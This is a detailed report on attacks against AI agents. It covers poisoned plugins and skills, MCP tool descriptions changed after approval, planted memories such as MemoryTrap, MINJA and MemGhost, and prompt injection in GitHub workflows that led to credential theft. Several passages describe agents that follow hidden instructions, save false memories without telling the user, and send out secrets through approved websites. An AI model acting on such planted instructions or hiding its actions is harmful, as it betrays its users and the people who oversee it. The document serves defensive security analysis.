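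A link can also turn bad when the skill's author has done nothing dishonest. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the firm Manifold Security found some placeholder domains, the made-up web addresses that programmers put in examples, sending visitors to scam pages. These domains appeared in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that the server showed them only to some visitors.

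### A pinned version that four agents didn't verify

Pinning a plugin to one reviewed version should prevent this kind of swap, at least for the plugin's own code. Marketplaces for coding agents do this through Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built on. Git identifies each saved version of a project, called a commit, by a 40-character hash of its contents. The marketplace reviews one commit and records its hash as the pin. The agent should then install exactly that commit, whatever the plugin's owner later does to the repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) points out that GitHub's documentation described pinned installs as immune to such changes.

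In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) asked Git for a plugin's pinned commit but never confirmed that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report a clean install of the reviewed version. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because a victim who already has the plugin doesn't need to do anything more.

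The attacker needs control of the repository, for example through a stolen maintainer account or a change of owner. AIR had earlier described a way to take over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, and said this affected 134,000 agents. Its claim that Plugin4Shell exposed "millions" of agents refers to installations open to attack, not known victims. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, which seems to conflict with its two previous reports.

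The marketplace had reviewed the right code and recorded the right hash, but it isn't involved in installation, so it couldn't check the files that arrived. The agent had both the hash and the files but didn't compare them. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent, after fetching the code, checks which commit is present and stops unless it matches the pin. AIR argues that marketplaces can't fix the vulnerability themselves. They could block one variant by accepting plugins only from certain code-hosting sites, but that would exclude sites the agents officially support and wouldn't protect Gemini CLI.

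AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on September 27:

| Agent | Outcome | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released June 16 | Release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on August 12 | Changelog lists a check on plugin commits |
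| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No matching changelog entry |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

The Codex changelog is the best independent confirmation that the flaw was real. For Claude Code, the fixed version number comes from AIR, which says Anthropic confirmed it. A user who reads release notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to hurry. As of September 18, none of the vendors had issued an advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard public identifier for tracking vulnerabilities.

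Four companies shipped agents with the same omission. Running two of these agents so that one might catch what the other missed would not have helped here, because both would have accepted the swapped plugin.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious later

On August 7, 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported research by Zenity Labs on attackers who cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. That figure may include repeat downloads by the same user and copies downloaded while the skill was still harmless, so it isn't a count of victims.

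In this case the package itself changed, so a scan of the new version could have detected the malicious code. A user who had pinned the earlier version would have kept the harmless copy, provided the agent verified the pin. A scan at first publication would have found nothing because that version was harmless.

Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's disclosure, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't delete copies on users' machines or in other repositories, so anyone who had installed one had to delete it by hand. Zenity also found that someone had reserved hundreds of empty package names, apparently for later attacks. Like AIR, Zenity sells protection against the problem it reported, but the removals by Vercel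 and GitHub give its finding some support.

### Approval by the user

Users also approve a tool once, but its description can change afterwards. The Model Context Protocol lets a server supply the description of each tool it offers, and the model reads this description to work out how to use the tool. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that changes the description after approval. The firm connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a second server of its own, which at first offered an innocuous tool. Once the user had approved the tool, the second server added hidden instructions to its description, and the agent followed them, using its legitimate WhatsApp access to send out the user's message history. The WhatsApp server worked correctly throughout, and the user had approved both connections without ever seeing the hidden instructions.

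Red Hat (2026), in its advice on securing plugins for Claude Code, points out that a plugin can pin a server's address, but whoever runs the server can change its replies without a commit, a review or an automated test. SafeHarness's signature on each tool description would catch the switch that Invariant Labs made, but not a tool that kept its description and began returning different results.

Coding agents ask for a wider kind of approval when a user opens a project. Claude Code, for example, asks whether the user trusts the files in the folder and remembers the answer in later sessions. The approval applies to the folder, so it also covers files added later, when the user downloads colleagues' latest work. Those files can include configuration that makes the agent run programs.

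Anthropic says trust works this way by design. According to the vendor blog Phoenix Security, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code deliberately skips the trust question in non-interactive mode, which automated systems use when nobody is at the keyboard. It also compared the agent's behavior to Git's credential helper, a long-standing setting that names a program for Git to run when it needs a password. On this view, developer tools routinely run programs named in configuration, and the user is responsible for deciding whose configuration to accept. There is also a practical reason not to ask again after every change to a busy project. The agent would ask many times a day, and people would soon click "yes" without reading.

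Phoenix Security accepts the comparison but draws the opposite lesson. Git's credential helper has had seven CVEs since 2020, and Git's developers responded by adding input checks that Claude Code lacks. The objection is strongest for automated systems, because the argument about tiresome questions assumes a person who could answer them. Outsiders are also most likely to have influenced the configuration in these systems, for instance by proposing a change to a public project. An automated run could refuse any configuration that has changed since a person last approved it, without interrupting anyone.

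Asking for approval again helps only if the prompt describes what will happen and the user is the one who answers. In July 2026 the security firm Wiz disclosed GhostApproval, a flaw that bypassed the approval step in six major coding assistants. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) traces the flaw to symlinks, file-system entries that redirect a program from one file to another. An approval prompt that names the symlink may not identify the file the agent will reach through it.

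The same month, Manifold reported that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension didn't verify that a click came from the user. Software can also generate clicks, so a click counts as consent only if the program receiving it checks where it came from. As with GhostApproval, this flaw can cause harm even if nothing changes after the approval. The later stages received a permission that looked valid, with nothing to indicate that it should be checked again.

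### What malicious skills do at run time

If a malicious skill gets past the scan, the remaining protections are the agent's own behavior and the limits around it. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests these protections with a benchmark of 141 tasks, each of which pairs an ordinary request, such as editing a slide deck, with an installed skill. In 91 tasks, the skill contains a malicious step. The other 50 use similar but harmless skills to detect agents that refuse legitimate work.

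Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub. Zhuang and colleagues made the other 81 by adding malicious behavior to popular harmless skills. They spread the attacks across 16 kinds of harm, including leaked data and altered configuration, instead of matching how often each occurs in marketplaces. The results therefore measure exposure to a wide range of attacks, not how often users encounter them. Each agent ran in a sandbox with fake credentials and a simulated network. An attack counted as successful only if the run showed a sign of success the researchers had specified in advance, and GPT-5.4-mini judged the cases that needed interpretation.

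Before running any agents, Zhuang and colleagues gave the same packages to several scanners. Cisco's static scanner flagged 26 of the 91 malicious packages. The best scanner from earlier research, which combines pattern matching with a language model, flagged 50, missing 45%. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, flagged none. The team's own LLM judge flagged 80, along with 2 of the 50 harmless packages. It might do worse on attacks designed by other people, because the same team designed the benchmark and the judge's instructions drew on expert analysis of plausible skill attacks.

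The agents then ran the tasks in two setups. In the plain setup, the model had a minimal set of tools. In the other, a full product such as Claude Code or Codex CLI managed the model, while the benchmark still carried out the model's actions in the sandbox. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, gives successful attacks as a share of those that either succeeded or were explicitly blocked. It leaves out runs in which the attack never started or the evidence was unclear.

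| Model | Setup | Succeeded | Blocked | Other | Success when confronted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Plain | 43 | 0 | 48 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 | 97% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 55 | 0 | 36 | 100% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 35 | 96% |
| Claude Haiku | Plain | 27 | 1 | 63 | 96% |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 17 | 30 | 44 | 36% |
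| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 | 37% |

Zhuang and colleagues emphasize that Claude Code raised the number of attacks Sonnet blocked from 30 to 56. Successful attacks also nearly doubled, from 17 to 33. Both numbers probably rose because the model reached the malicious step far more often in Claude Code and, once there, resisted at about the same rate as before. The comparison is rough because the model doesn't face the same set of attacks in both setups. Still, the success rate in the last column barely differs between the setups for any of the four models, so there is little sign that the surrounding product added much protection of its own.

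In the plain setup, attacks succeeded most often against two other models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (75 of 91 tasks) and GLM 5.1 (73 of 91). Zhuang and colleagues also ran models inside OpenClaw, but set those results aside because the combination was unstable.

They also tested whether a user's standing instructions and saved memory affect the result, by giving Sonnet in Claude Code a solo developer's profile. Blocked attacks fell from 56 to 52, which they read as evidence that the environment matters, but successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31. Differences this small could easily be chance variation between runs.

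The kind of attack mattered more. Agents did comparatively well against injected instructions and hidden text, which several of them recognized as suspicious. They did worst when an attack changed system settings, planted bad configuration or abused a connection to a tool server, because those steps look like normal setup work. AIR's skill also reached agents through a setup step.

It would be useful to know how many attacks would get past both a scanner and a cautious agent. The best earlier scanner missed 41 packages, and Sonnet in Claude Code let 33 attacks succeed. If those failures were independent, about 15 of the 91 attacks would get past both. From the totals alone, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 33, depending on how often the scanner and the model fail on the same skills. AgentTrap also kept each package unchanged between the scan and the run, so its scanner results don't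 account for the weakness that AIR exploited.

### What rechecking, hashing and run-time limits leave open

Rescanning a component each time the agent loads it could catch changes inside the package, such as the code added to Zenity's cloned skills. The same approach works for tool descriptions if the client compares or rescans them at every connection. Rescanning would do little against AIR's skill, whose files never changed. A scanner could also follow links, but a page can change between the scan and the agent's visit, and a server can show the scanner a clean page and the agent a different one. The scanner can also miss malicious content on any rescan.

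Hashes can detect changed content without anyone having to recognize it as malicious. A reviewer could record a hash for every file in a skill and every page it refers to, and the agent could refuse anything that doesn't match. This check would have blocked AIR's replacement page, as well as any configuration file that changed in a trusted folder. But legitimate documentation changes often, and each correction would stop the skill until someone reviewed it. The reviewer would also have to review and hash everything a page leads to, such as an installer and the packages it downloads. Live material, such as search results or a server's replies, has no fixed content to hash. A matching hash shows only that the content is what the reviewer saw, so anything malicious the reviewer missed would still pass.

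Limits at run time apply regardless of when a component changed or which check missed it. A block on unapproved outgoing traffic could have kept AIR's script from sending anything, and Zhuang and colleagues note that read-only access to files can stop a skill from altering or deleting them. But a skill that builds web pages with an online service has legitimate reasons to install software and contact outside servers, so limits strict enough to stop the script might also stop the skill from working. These limits also don't establish who gave an approval, so if the agent asks permission to exceed a limit and accepts a forged click, the limit no longer holds.

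Limits on a single session also miss effects that outlast it. Some of AgentTrap's malicious skills write settings or instructions that the agent will trust in future sessions, even if the user has removed the skill by then.

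## Planted memories that take effect in a later session

Claude Code keeps notes on each project and reads them again in later sessions. Cisco researchers found that installing one malicious package could rewrite those notes and change the agent's advice in every project on the machine. They named the attack MemoryTrap, reported it to Anthropic and published it by April 2026.

### MemoryTrap

In Cisco's test, the user asked Claude Code to set up a downloaded project. The agent offered to install some missing packages, and the user approved and accepted the prompt about trusting the folder. The packages came through npm, the main distribution system for JavaScript code, which lets a package run its own script during installation. This script overwrote the memory file of every project on the machine. It also added a hook to the user's global settings, and Claude Code put that hook's output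 into the model's context before every prompt. Finally, the script switched memory loading back on if the user had disabled it.

The version Cisco tested copied the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model's answers. Every later session therefore included the planted text, in any project and even after a restart. The researchers first planted a harmless rule about how to begin each reply, and the agent followed it every time. They then planted bad security guidance and asked where to store an API key, a password that one program uses to access another. The agent recommended putting the key directly in the project's source code, advised against the safer alternatives and gave no warning.

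The user had approved an installation and a folder, but not a change to memory. A filter on incoming text would have had little to examine, because the harmful part arrived as a program. A check on memory writes could also have missed the change. AgentWard's prototype runs its memory check when a tool call is about to change a memory file, but here the tool call installed a package, and the package's script changed the memory. In the later session, the agent read no outside content. A reviewer comparing its answer with its instructions would have found that they matched, because the planted text was among the instructions. Cisco didn't test any such filters or reviewers, so these conclusions are based only on when each check runs.

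Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, which gives a planted entry less authority over the model. One of the Cisco researchers, writing in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, calls this the right fix for the attack path they found. Neither account mentions a change to the hook, or anything that stops an installation script from editing memory files. According to Cisco, Anthropic regards the user as fully trusted, deliberately allows scripts running as that user to change settings and memories, and expects users to vet the packages they install.

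Anthropic has a point, since a malicious script with the user's permissions could steal files without involving an agent. But the memory attack lasts longer. A user who deletes the package and the project still gets the bad advice, which looks like the agent's normal output. *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Help Net Security's interview with Idan Habler, one of the researchers, says in its introduction that MemoryTrap also showed spread between users and subagents. Cisco's own report demonstrates spread only across one user's sessions and projects, and describes harm to teammates as a possibility.

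### How a memory loses its origin

MemoryTrap needed to run code on the user's machine, but many memory attacks need only text that the agent reads. Suppose the agent in the calendar task reads on a web page that the conference starts on June 3 and saves a note of this. When the page arrives, an input filter can detect that the claim comes from a website, but the saved note may contain only the date. A month later, the agent retrieves the note alongside things the user said, with nothing to distinguish them. Habler calls this mixing of trusted and untrusted material "trust laundering".

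When information arrives, a check can take its source into account but not how the agent will use it. By the time a later check can examine that use, the source is usually no longer available. A check at the moment of saving covers a single entry, which often looks reasonable. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to prioritize urgent-looking emails, which does no harm until one of those emails is a phishing attempt. The paper cites an earlier benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned entries.

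The delay can also depend on the topic. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted memory that stays dormant until the user discusses something sensitive, so testing the agent on other topics would not reveal it.

A planted memory causes harm only if the agent stores it, retrieves it and acts on it. Some published experiments don't measure all three steps.

### MINJA and MemoryGraft

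Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, studied agents that store all their users' queries in one shared memory. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker has no direct access to that memory and only asks the agent questions. These lead the agent to record a false link, for example between two patients. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves those records as examples and looks up the second patient instead.

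The experiments covered a shopping agent, a health-record agent and a question-answering agent. All three were tested with GPT-4, and two were also tested with GPT-4o. Each trial mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 ordinary ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries planted a malicious record, and 76.8% of later queries about the victim produced the attacker's reasoning. The second rate ranged from 57.0% on one hospital dataset to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

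The memories started with four records or none, so the attacker's records had few others to compete with. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, success on that hospital dataset fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. Success stayed above 80% on a second hospital dataset and in the shopping task, so a fuller memory isn't reliable protection. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* cites a January 2026 paper that calls MINJA's conditions idealized and its performance in realistic deployments understudied.

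In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false experiences in an agent's memory. Some agents save records of successful tasks and imitate them when a similar task comes up. The attack adds records that present unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check, as past successes. It reaches the agent through a document containing code that the agent runs.

The test used the data-analysis agent of MetaGPT, an open-source framework, with GPT-4o. The agent's memory held 100 harmless records and 10 poisoned ones (9% of the total). Across 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned. It combined the results of a keyword search and a search by meaning, which gave each poisoned record two chances to be retrieved.

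Srivastava and He write that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but the only figure they report, 47.9%, is the share of retrieved records that were poisoned, which doesn't measure harm. The attacker's document also supplied the 100 harmless records, and the researchers wrote the 12 requests. The result shows that a few well-placed records can crowd out many others, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent would retrieve poisoned records if its memory came from a year of real work.

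### Memories planted by one email

Two studies from July 2026 planted memories in a more realistic way. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent misleading emails to five assistant designs running on four models. In one example, an email gives a false new address for a colleague, and the assistant later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. The assistants stored about 98% of the planted memories, and about 60% later took effect.

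Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, test an attack called MemGhost, in which the attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. Their test is stricter because the attack succeeds only if the agent saves the false memory, gives the user no sign of having done so, and acts on it in a new session. With GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases when the agent checked email on a schedule, and in 75.0% when a user asked it to. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 71.4% and 48.2%. Five simpler, hand-written attacks never succeeded against either model. The tests used real agent products and a real email server, but the inboxes and false memories came from the researchers' benchmark.

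They also tried defenses at different points along the path. A filter on incoming email missed 91.6% of the attacks. A monitor that reviewed everything the agent did during the planting session missed 93.5% on OpenClaw and 40.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The paper doesn't report how often both defenses missed the same attack, but if the two OpenClaw figures cover the same emails, at least 85% of the attacks got past both.

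The most informative test added a request that the agent tell the user what it had checked and done. The table compares results without and with that request in cases where a user was present.

| Model | False memory saved | Later behavior affected | Full success, including concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenClaw) | 94.6% → 67.9% | 87.5% → 48.2% | 75.0% → 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% → 94.6% | 89.3% → 87.5% | 71.4% → 19.6% |
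| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% → 33.9% | 48.2% → 33.9% | 48.2% → 23.2% |

Under the strict definition, the attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 falls almost to zero. But the agent still saved the false memory about two thirds of the time, and the memory affected nearly half of the later sessions. The request gives users a chance to notice the problem, but it protects them only if they read the report and delete the entry. It doesn't help with scheduled runs, when nobody is waiting for a reply.

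Averaged over six models, MemGhost was less effective with false memories about cybersecurity, because models that had saved the bad advice occasionally declined to apply it. They rarely did so with false memories in the benchmark's other categories, such as money and health.

### Forcepoint's threat model

TechRadar reported on August 9, 2026 on a threat model from the security firm Forcepoint. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes this invented case, in which a travel assistant reads a web page whose hidden text names a fake company as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is canceled, and the assistant recommends the fake company.

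Faizan proposes scoring each memory for risk before storing it. A request to remember something for the future adds 30 points, as does an unfamiliar contact or vendor. A conflict with an existing memory adds 40, and a sensitive subject such as banking adds 20. The system would reject or quarantine high-scoring memories, mark them as untrusted, or ask the user to confirm them.

None of this was tested on an AI agent. The accompanying program is a short keyword-matching simulation with no language model, and Faizan calls it "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". Forcepoint's marketing page nevertheless lists the attack under the heading "Working Exploits, Not Theory". The simulation also doesn't implement the proposed defense. It saves every memory without a check and scores memories only on retrieval, a step the article describes as a future improvement. Its rules would also block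 a harmless, unconfirmed note containing the word "booking".

There is better evidence that commercial assistants have had this weakness. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, describe an earlier attack, SpAIware, that used indirect prompt injection to write to ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI took more than two months to patch the vulnerability.

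### Approval of writes and provenance labels

Habler recommends managing memories like passwords and system settings, by recording where each one came from, giving it an expiry date and requiring explicit authorization.

Authorization applies before a memory enters storage. The strictest saving policy that Torres and colleagues tested reduced successful attacks to about 15%. Adding a screen on retrieved memories brought the figure below 12%, except with a Llama model, where it was about 20%. For the other models, the screen stopped perhaps a fifth or a little more of the attacks that the saving policy had missed. The screen looks for hidden directives, so it may miss a false statement that contains none, such as a wrong address for a colleague.

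How well a check detects attacks can depend heavily on which attacks its designer expects. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious queries before the agent recorded them. With instructions written for the health-record agent, it caught 261 of 270 attack queries against that agent, but none of the 225 aimed at the other two agents. With general instructions, it caught 82 of those 225, but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on one of the hospital datasets.

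Asking the user to approve each memory write avoids relying on a model, but it works only if someone is present and the write passes through the agent. No one is present during scheduled email checks, and MemoryTrap's write doesn't pass through the agent.

Provenance labels could link the session where a memory is planted to the one where it takes effect, because a label attached on arrival is still available at retrieval if it survives summarizing. The label also has to be hard to forge. Karamchandani and colleagues assumed an attacker who can write to memory directly, and planted fake records of safety checks that the agent had supposedly already done. The records listed the agent as their source, and the provenance layer in the researchers' own defense, SENTINEL, accepted this and rated them as trusted.

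Srivastava and He propose a stronger version but haven't tested it. The agent would sign each record with a secret key after completing a task successfully, and ignore any record without a valid signature. This should stop outsiders from adding records directly. But in MINJA and both email attacks, the agent writes the false memory, so its signature could be valid. The user also needs to know where the agent got the information, which the signature wouldn't show.

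### A-MemGuard and other checks at retrieval

A-MemGuard works on the second half of the path, between retrieval and action. For each request, the agent retrieves several memories and reasons separately from each one. A-MemGuard scores how far each line of reasoning departs from the others and discards the memory behind any line that scores above a threshold. It stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson", and the agent has to revise any later plan that resembles one. A-MemGuard doesn't need to know where a memory came from, so it could work even after the origin is lost.

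Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 95%, and by over 97% on a health-record agent. The reduction was smaller, at more than 60%, against indirect attacks, which trick the agent into saving the bad record itself. Wei and colleagues assume that most of the agent's memories are harmless, but A-MemGuard compares only the memories the agent retrieves. In MemoryGraft, 91% of the records in memory were harmless, yet the agent retrieved about four records per request and nearly two of them were poisoned. That would leave A-MemGuard without a clear harmless majority, although Karamchandani and colleagues list MemoryGraft among the attacks it detects.

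Their own attack reverses the majority by planting forged records that support one another. On a health-record agent, it succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models, with or without A-MemGuard. A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent, differences small enough to be due to chance. This is a harder test for a defense than the email attacks because the attacker has direct access to memory.

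*MAFIA* (August 2026) reports a different problem, found in a test of A-MemGuard's official checker with GPT-5.4-mini on hospital records. The checker flagged 72% to 81% of the poisoned records that the agent retrieved, but also 41% to 48% of the harmless ones. An agent that discards that many good memories loses much of the benefit of having them.

In other settings, A-MemGuard has nothing to compare. Torres and colleagues argue that it can't apply to memories that store facts, since a fact such as a coworker's address has no reasoning attached. An adaptation of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) has to skip the comparison when the agent retrieves only one record.

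SENTINEL, which Karamchandani and colleagues built to defend against their own attack, has five layers. It applies some of them when a record is saved and all of them at retrieval. It cut the attack's success rate on the health-record agent from 100% to 0% and rejected none of 326 harmless records. Success stayed at 0% when the researchers removed any one of the first four layers but returned to 100% when they removed the fifth, so the fifth was in effect the only defense against this attack. That layer checks for wording and patterns typical of the forged records. In a preliminary test, it gave little protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and rephrased the records.

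### Expiry

Deleting memories after a set time limits how long a planted one can do harm, wherever it came from. In Forcepoint's example, a two-week limit would have removed the fake booking provider from memory before the flight was canceled, but it would also have removed the real provider's details. The limit offers no protection until the memory expires, and Dong and colleagues point out that MINJA's attacker can plant a record immediately before the victim's query.

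Agents can also renew a bad memory without the attacker's help. Wei and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent acts on a poisoned record and saves the outcome as a new example to follow. Unless the new record inherits the old one's expiry date, each cycle extends the time the error stays in memory.

Memories can also be retired without a fixed expiry date. *MemGuard* (2026), a separate system despite the similar name, gives each record a confidence rating, links conflicting records to each other, and archives records that become stale. Across four benchmarks, it did better than an otherwise similar agent that filtered records only once. The benchmarks tested reliability on ordinary tasks, with no attacker trying to make a false record look well supported.

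## Three coding agents and one GitHub issue

A planted memory can take weeks to do harm, but in an automated GitHub workflow, a stranger's text can lead to stolen credentials within a single run.

Public projects on GitHub usually let anyone with an account open an issue, a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. Busy projects receive more issues than their maintainers can sort, so some use a coding agent to label issues and look for duplicates. The agent runs inside a workflow, a set of steps that GitHub starts automatically when, for example, a new issue appears. The workflow runs on a temporary machine called a runner, which holds a token for making changes on GitHub, a key for the language model and sometimes credentials for cloud services. GMO Flatt Security reproduces one such workflow from Anthropic's Claude Code repository. That workflow gave the agent the issue's details and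 a GitHub token in the same step.

Nobody is present to approve each action, so the vendor or the project has to approve tools in advance. Input filtering isn't meant to be the main defense. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Code workflow component warns of prompt injection and states that attackers can bypass the component's text filter. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that this component could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent read untrusted content.

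Running the agent only on issues from trusted people is not enough protection, because this checks an issue's author but not its text. According to Tenki, which sells code-review software, the researcher RyotaK showed that an attacker could steal a token from a workflow open to everyone. The attacker could then use the token to rewrite a trusted user's issue after it had triggered a more privileged workflow but before Claude read it.

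At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of the security firm Novee demonstrated attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Meged tested each agent in its vendor's own repository with the default configuration, so customer misconfiguration could not explain the results. According to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026), each product marks something as safe at one stage, and a later component treats that mark as granting more authority than the original decision allowed.

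### Gemini CLI and the allowlist that wasn't enforced

Google's Gemini CLI repository ran the agent on every new issue, in a mode that approves all tool calls automatically. An allowlist was supposed to limit the agent to a couple of harmless commands, such as one that displays an issue. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, notes on the talk, explains that Gemini CLI checked this list only when it registered its tools, confirming that each entry named an existing command. It did not check the list again when the agent ran a command.

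Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes the same flaw from the execution side. In auto-approve mode, Gemini CLI ignored the detailed entries in the allowlist, so allowing one shell command allowed all of them. The registration code relied on the execution stage to enforce those entries, but the execution stage treated every call as already approved. Google had recommended a strict allowlist for this kind of workflow, but following that advice did not protect operators from this flaw.

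A second control failed in a similar way. Gemini CLI removed the secrets from the environment of the process that ran the agent's commands, but that process could still read them from its parent's environment. A check of the process's own environment would have found no secrets.

Dan Lisichkin, whom Google credits alongside Meged, reports in Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* that the runner also stored a cloud credential in a plain file. The account behind it had such broad permissions that an attacker could have used it to gain editing rights over a whole Google Cloud project. Google later clarified that this project was a sandbox used only for sorting Gemini CLI issues, which limits the damage Google itself faced. But the excessive permission came from the setup Google supplied to everyone who connected the agent to its cloud, so other projects could have had it too.

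Google rated the vulnerability 10.0, the maximum on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. The official entry for CVE-2026-12537, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), describes a different flaw from the same advisory and doesn't mention the allowlist. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded its configuration, so a malicious configuration file could run code on the host before the sandbox started. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 7.8 under version 3 of the scale, while the advisory lists 10.0 under version 3.1.

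Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1, announced in April. Gemini CLI now applies the allowlist in auto-approve mode and requires explicit trust in a folder even in automated runs. Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Code, which skips the trust question when it runs without a user. Google's change broke some existing workflows, and the company warned that others might fail silently until their owners adjusted the allowlist. An operator can still grant trust permanently with one setting, but Google tells operators whose workflows read strangers' text to follow its hardening guide first. Most workflows received the new version automatically, but operators who had pinned an older one, usually a sensible precaution, had to upgrade by hand.

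### Claude Code and the approved website

Meged's work on Claude Code took three rounds over about three months, because another attack was still possible after each of Anthropic's first two fixes. The table follows the account in *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*.

| Round | What the control examined | What it missed | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shell commands, with 23 checks for dangerous patterns | An option of an approved Git command that makes Git start another program | Removed most shell access and listed the permitted commands |
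| 2 | Whether a command only reads files, and whether it stays in the project folder | Commands covered by the first rule but not the second | Closed the channel that published the results |
| 3 | Whether a web address belongs to a pre-approved site | Who controls the page, and what a visit to it reveals | Changed Claude Code in version 2.1.163 |

In the first round, the checks searched for symbols that can be used to insert one command into another, but Meged's command contained none. Its option passed the checks as ordinary text, but Git treated it as the name of a program and ran it. Better detection of suspicious symbols would not have helped, because the danger came from how Git handles the text.

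The second round depended on a mismatch between two lists in Claude Code. One contained more than 40 read-only commands that the agent could run without asking. The other contained the commands that were restricted to the project folder, but it was shorter, so some read-only commands could read any file on the runner. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier, though it would be interested in a case that led to data theft.

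That position is reasonable for a developer's laptop, where the agent works for the person who owns the files. On a runner, the same ability to read files exposes the workflow's credentials. Meged read the credentials and extracted them through a reporting option that wrote the agent's tool results into the job summary. Anthropic has blocked this route. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities, but none of the three fixes described in the notes limits the agent's ability to read files.

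So in the third round Meged could still read secrets and needed only a new way to send them out. Claude Code's web-fetching tool normally asks for permission before visiting an unfamiliar site, but about 98 sites were exempt so that agents could look up documentation without interruption. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model and download counts are public. Fetching a certain file from a model's page counts as a download, so an attacker who controlled which pages the agent fetched could encode a secret in those counts. A filter searching outgoing requests for credentials would have found none, because the information was in the choice of pages. EchoLeak, covered in the next section, also sent data out through an approved domain.

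The two stages here are loading, when Claude Code reads its list of approved sites, and execution, when the agent contacts one. The listed sites had been judged safe to read from, but the fetching tool treated the list as permission to contact any page on them, including pages an attacker had made. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-54316, these requests also bypassed the restrictions operators can place on the agent's tools. As with Gemini CLI, an operator could have set a sensible limit that the product then didn't apply.

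The CVE covers only the website flaw and has a score of 6.0, or medium. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives a draft score of 5.3. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, calls the whole set of findings critical and lists this CVE beside the command execution from the first round, which the CVE doesn't describe. Both judgments can be fair, because a web request that reveals a little information isn't serious until the agent can also read secrets. Anthropic didn't regard the file reading as a vulnerability. When each flaw is rated separately, no one rates the attack path that combines them.

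Versions from 0.2.54 to the last one before the fix are affected. Anthropic's advisory, as reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594*, credits Novee and notes that users with automatic updates had already received the new version.

### Codex and the shared folder

OpenAI had split its workflow for spotting duplicate issues into two Codex runs, a more careful design than giving one agent both jobs. The first run read and classified the issue without a GitHub token. An ordinary program then checked the classification against fixed rules. The second run held the token and applied the label. An attacker who misled the first run should have been able to cause only a wrong label.

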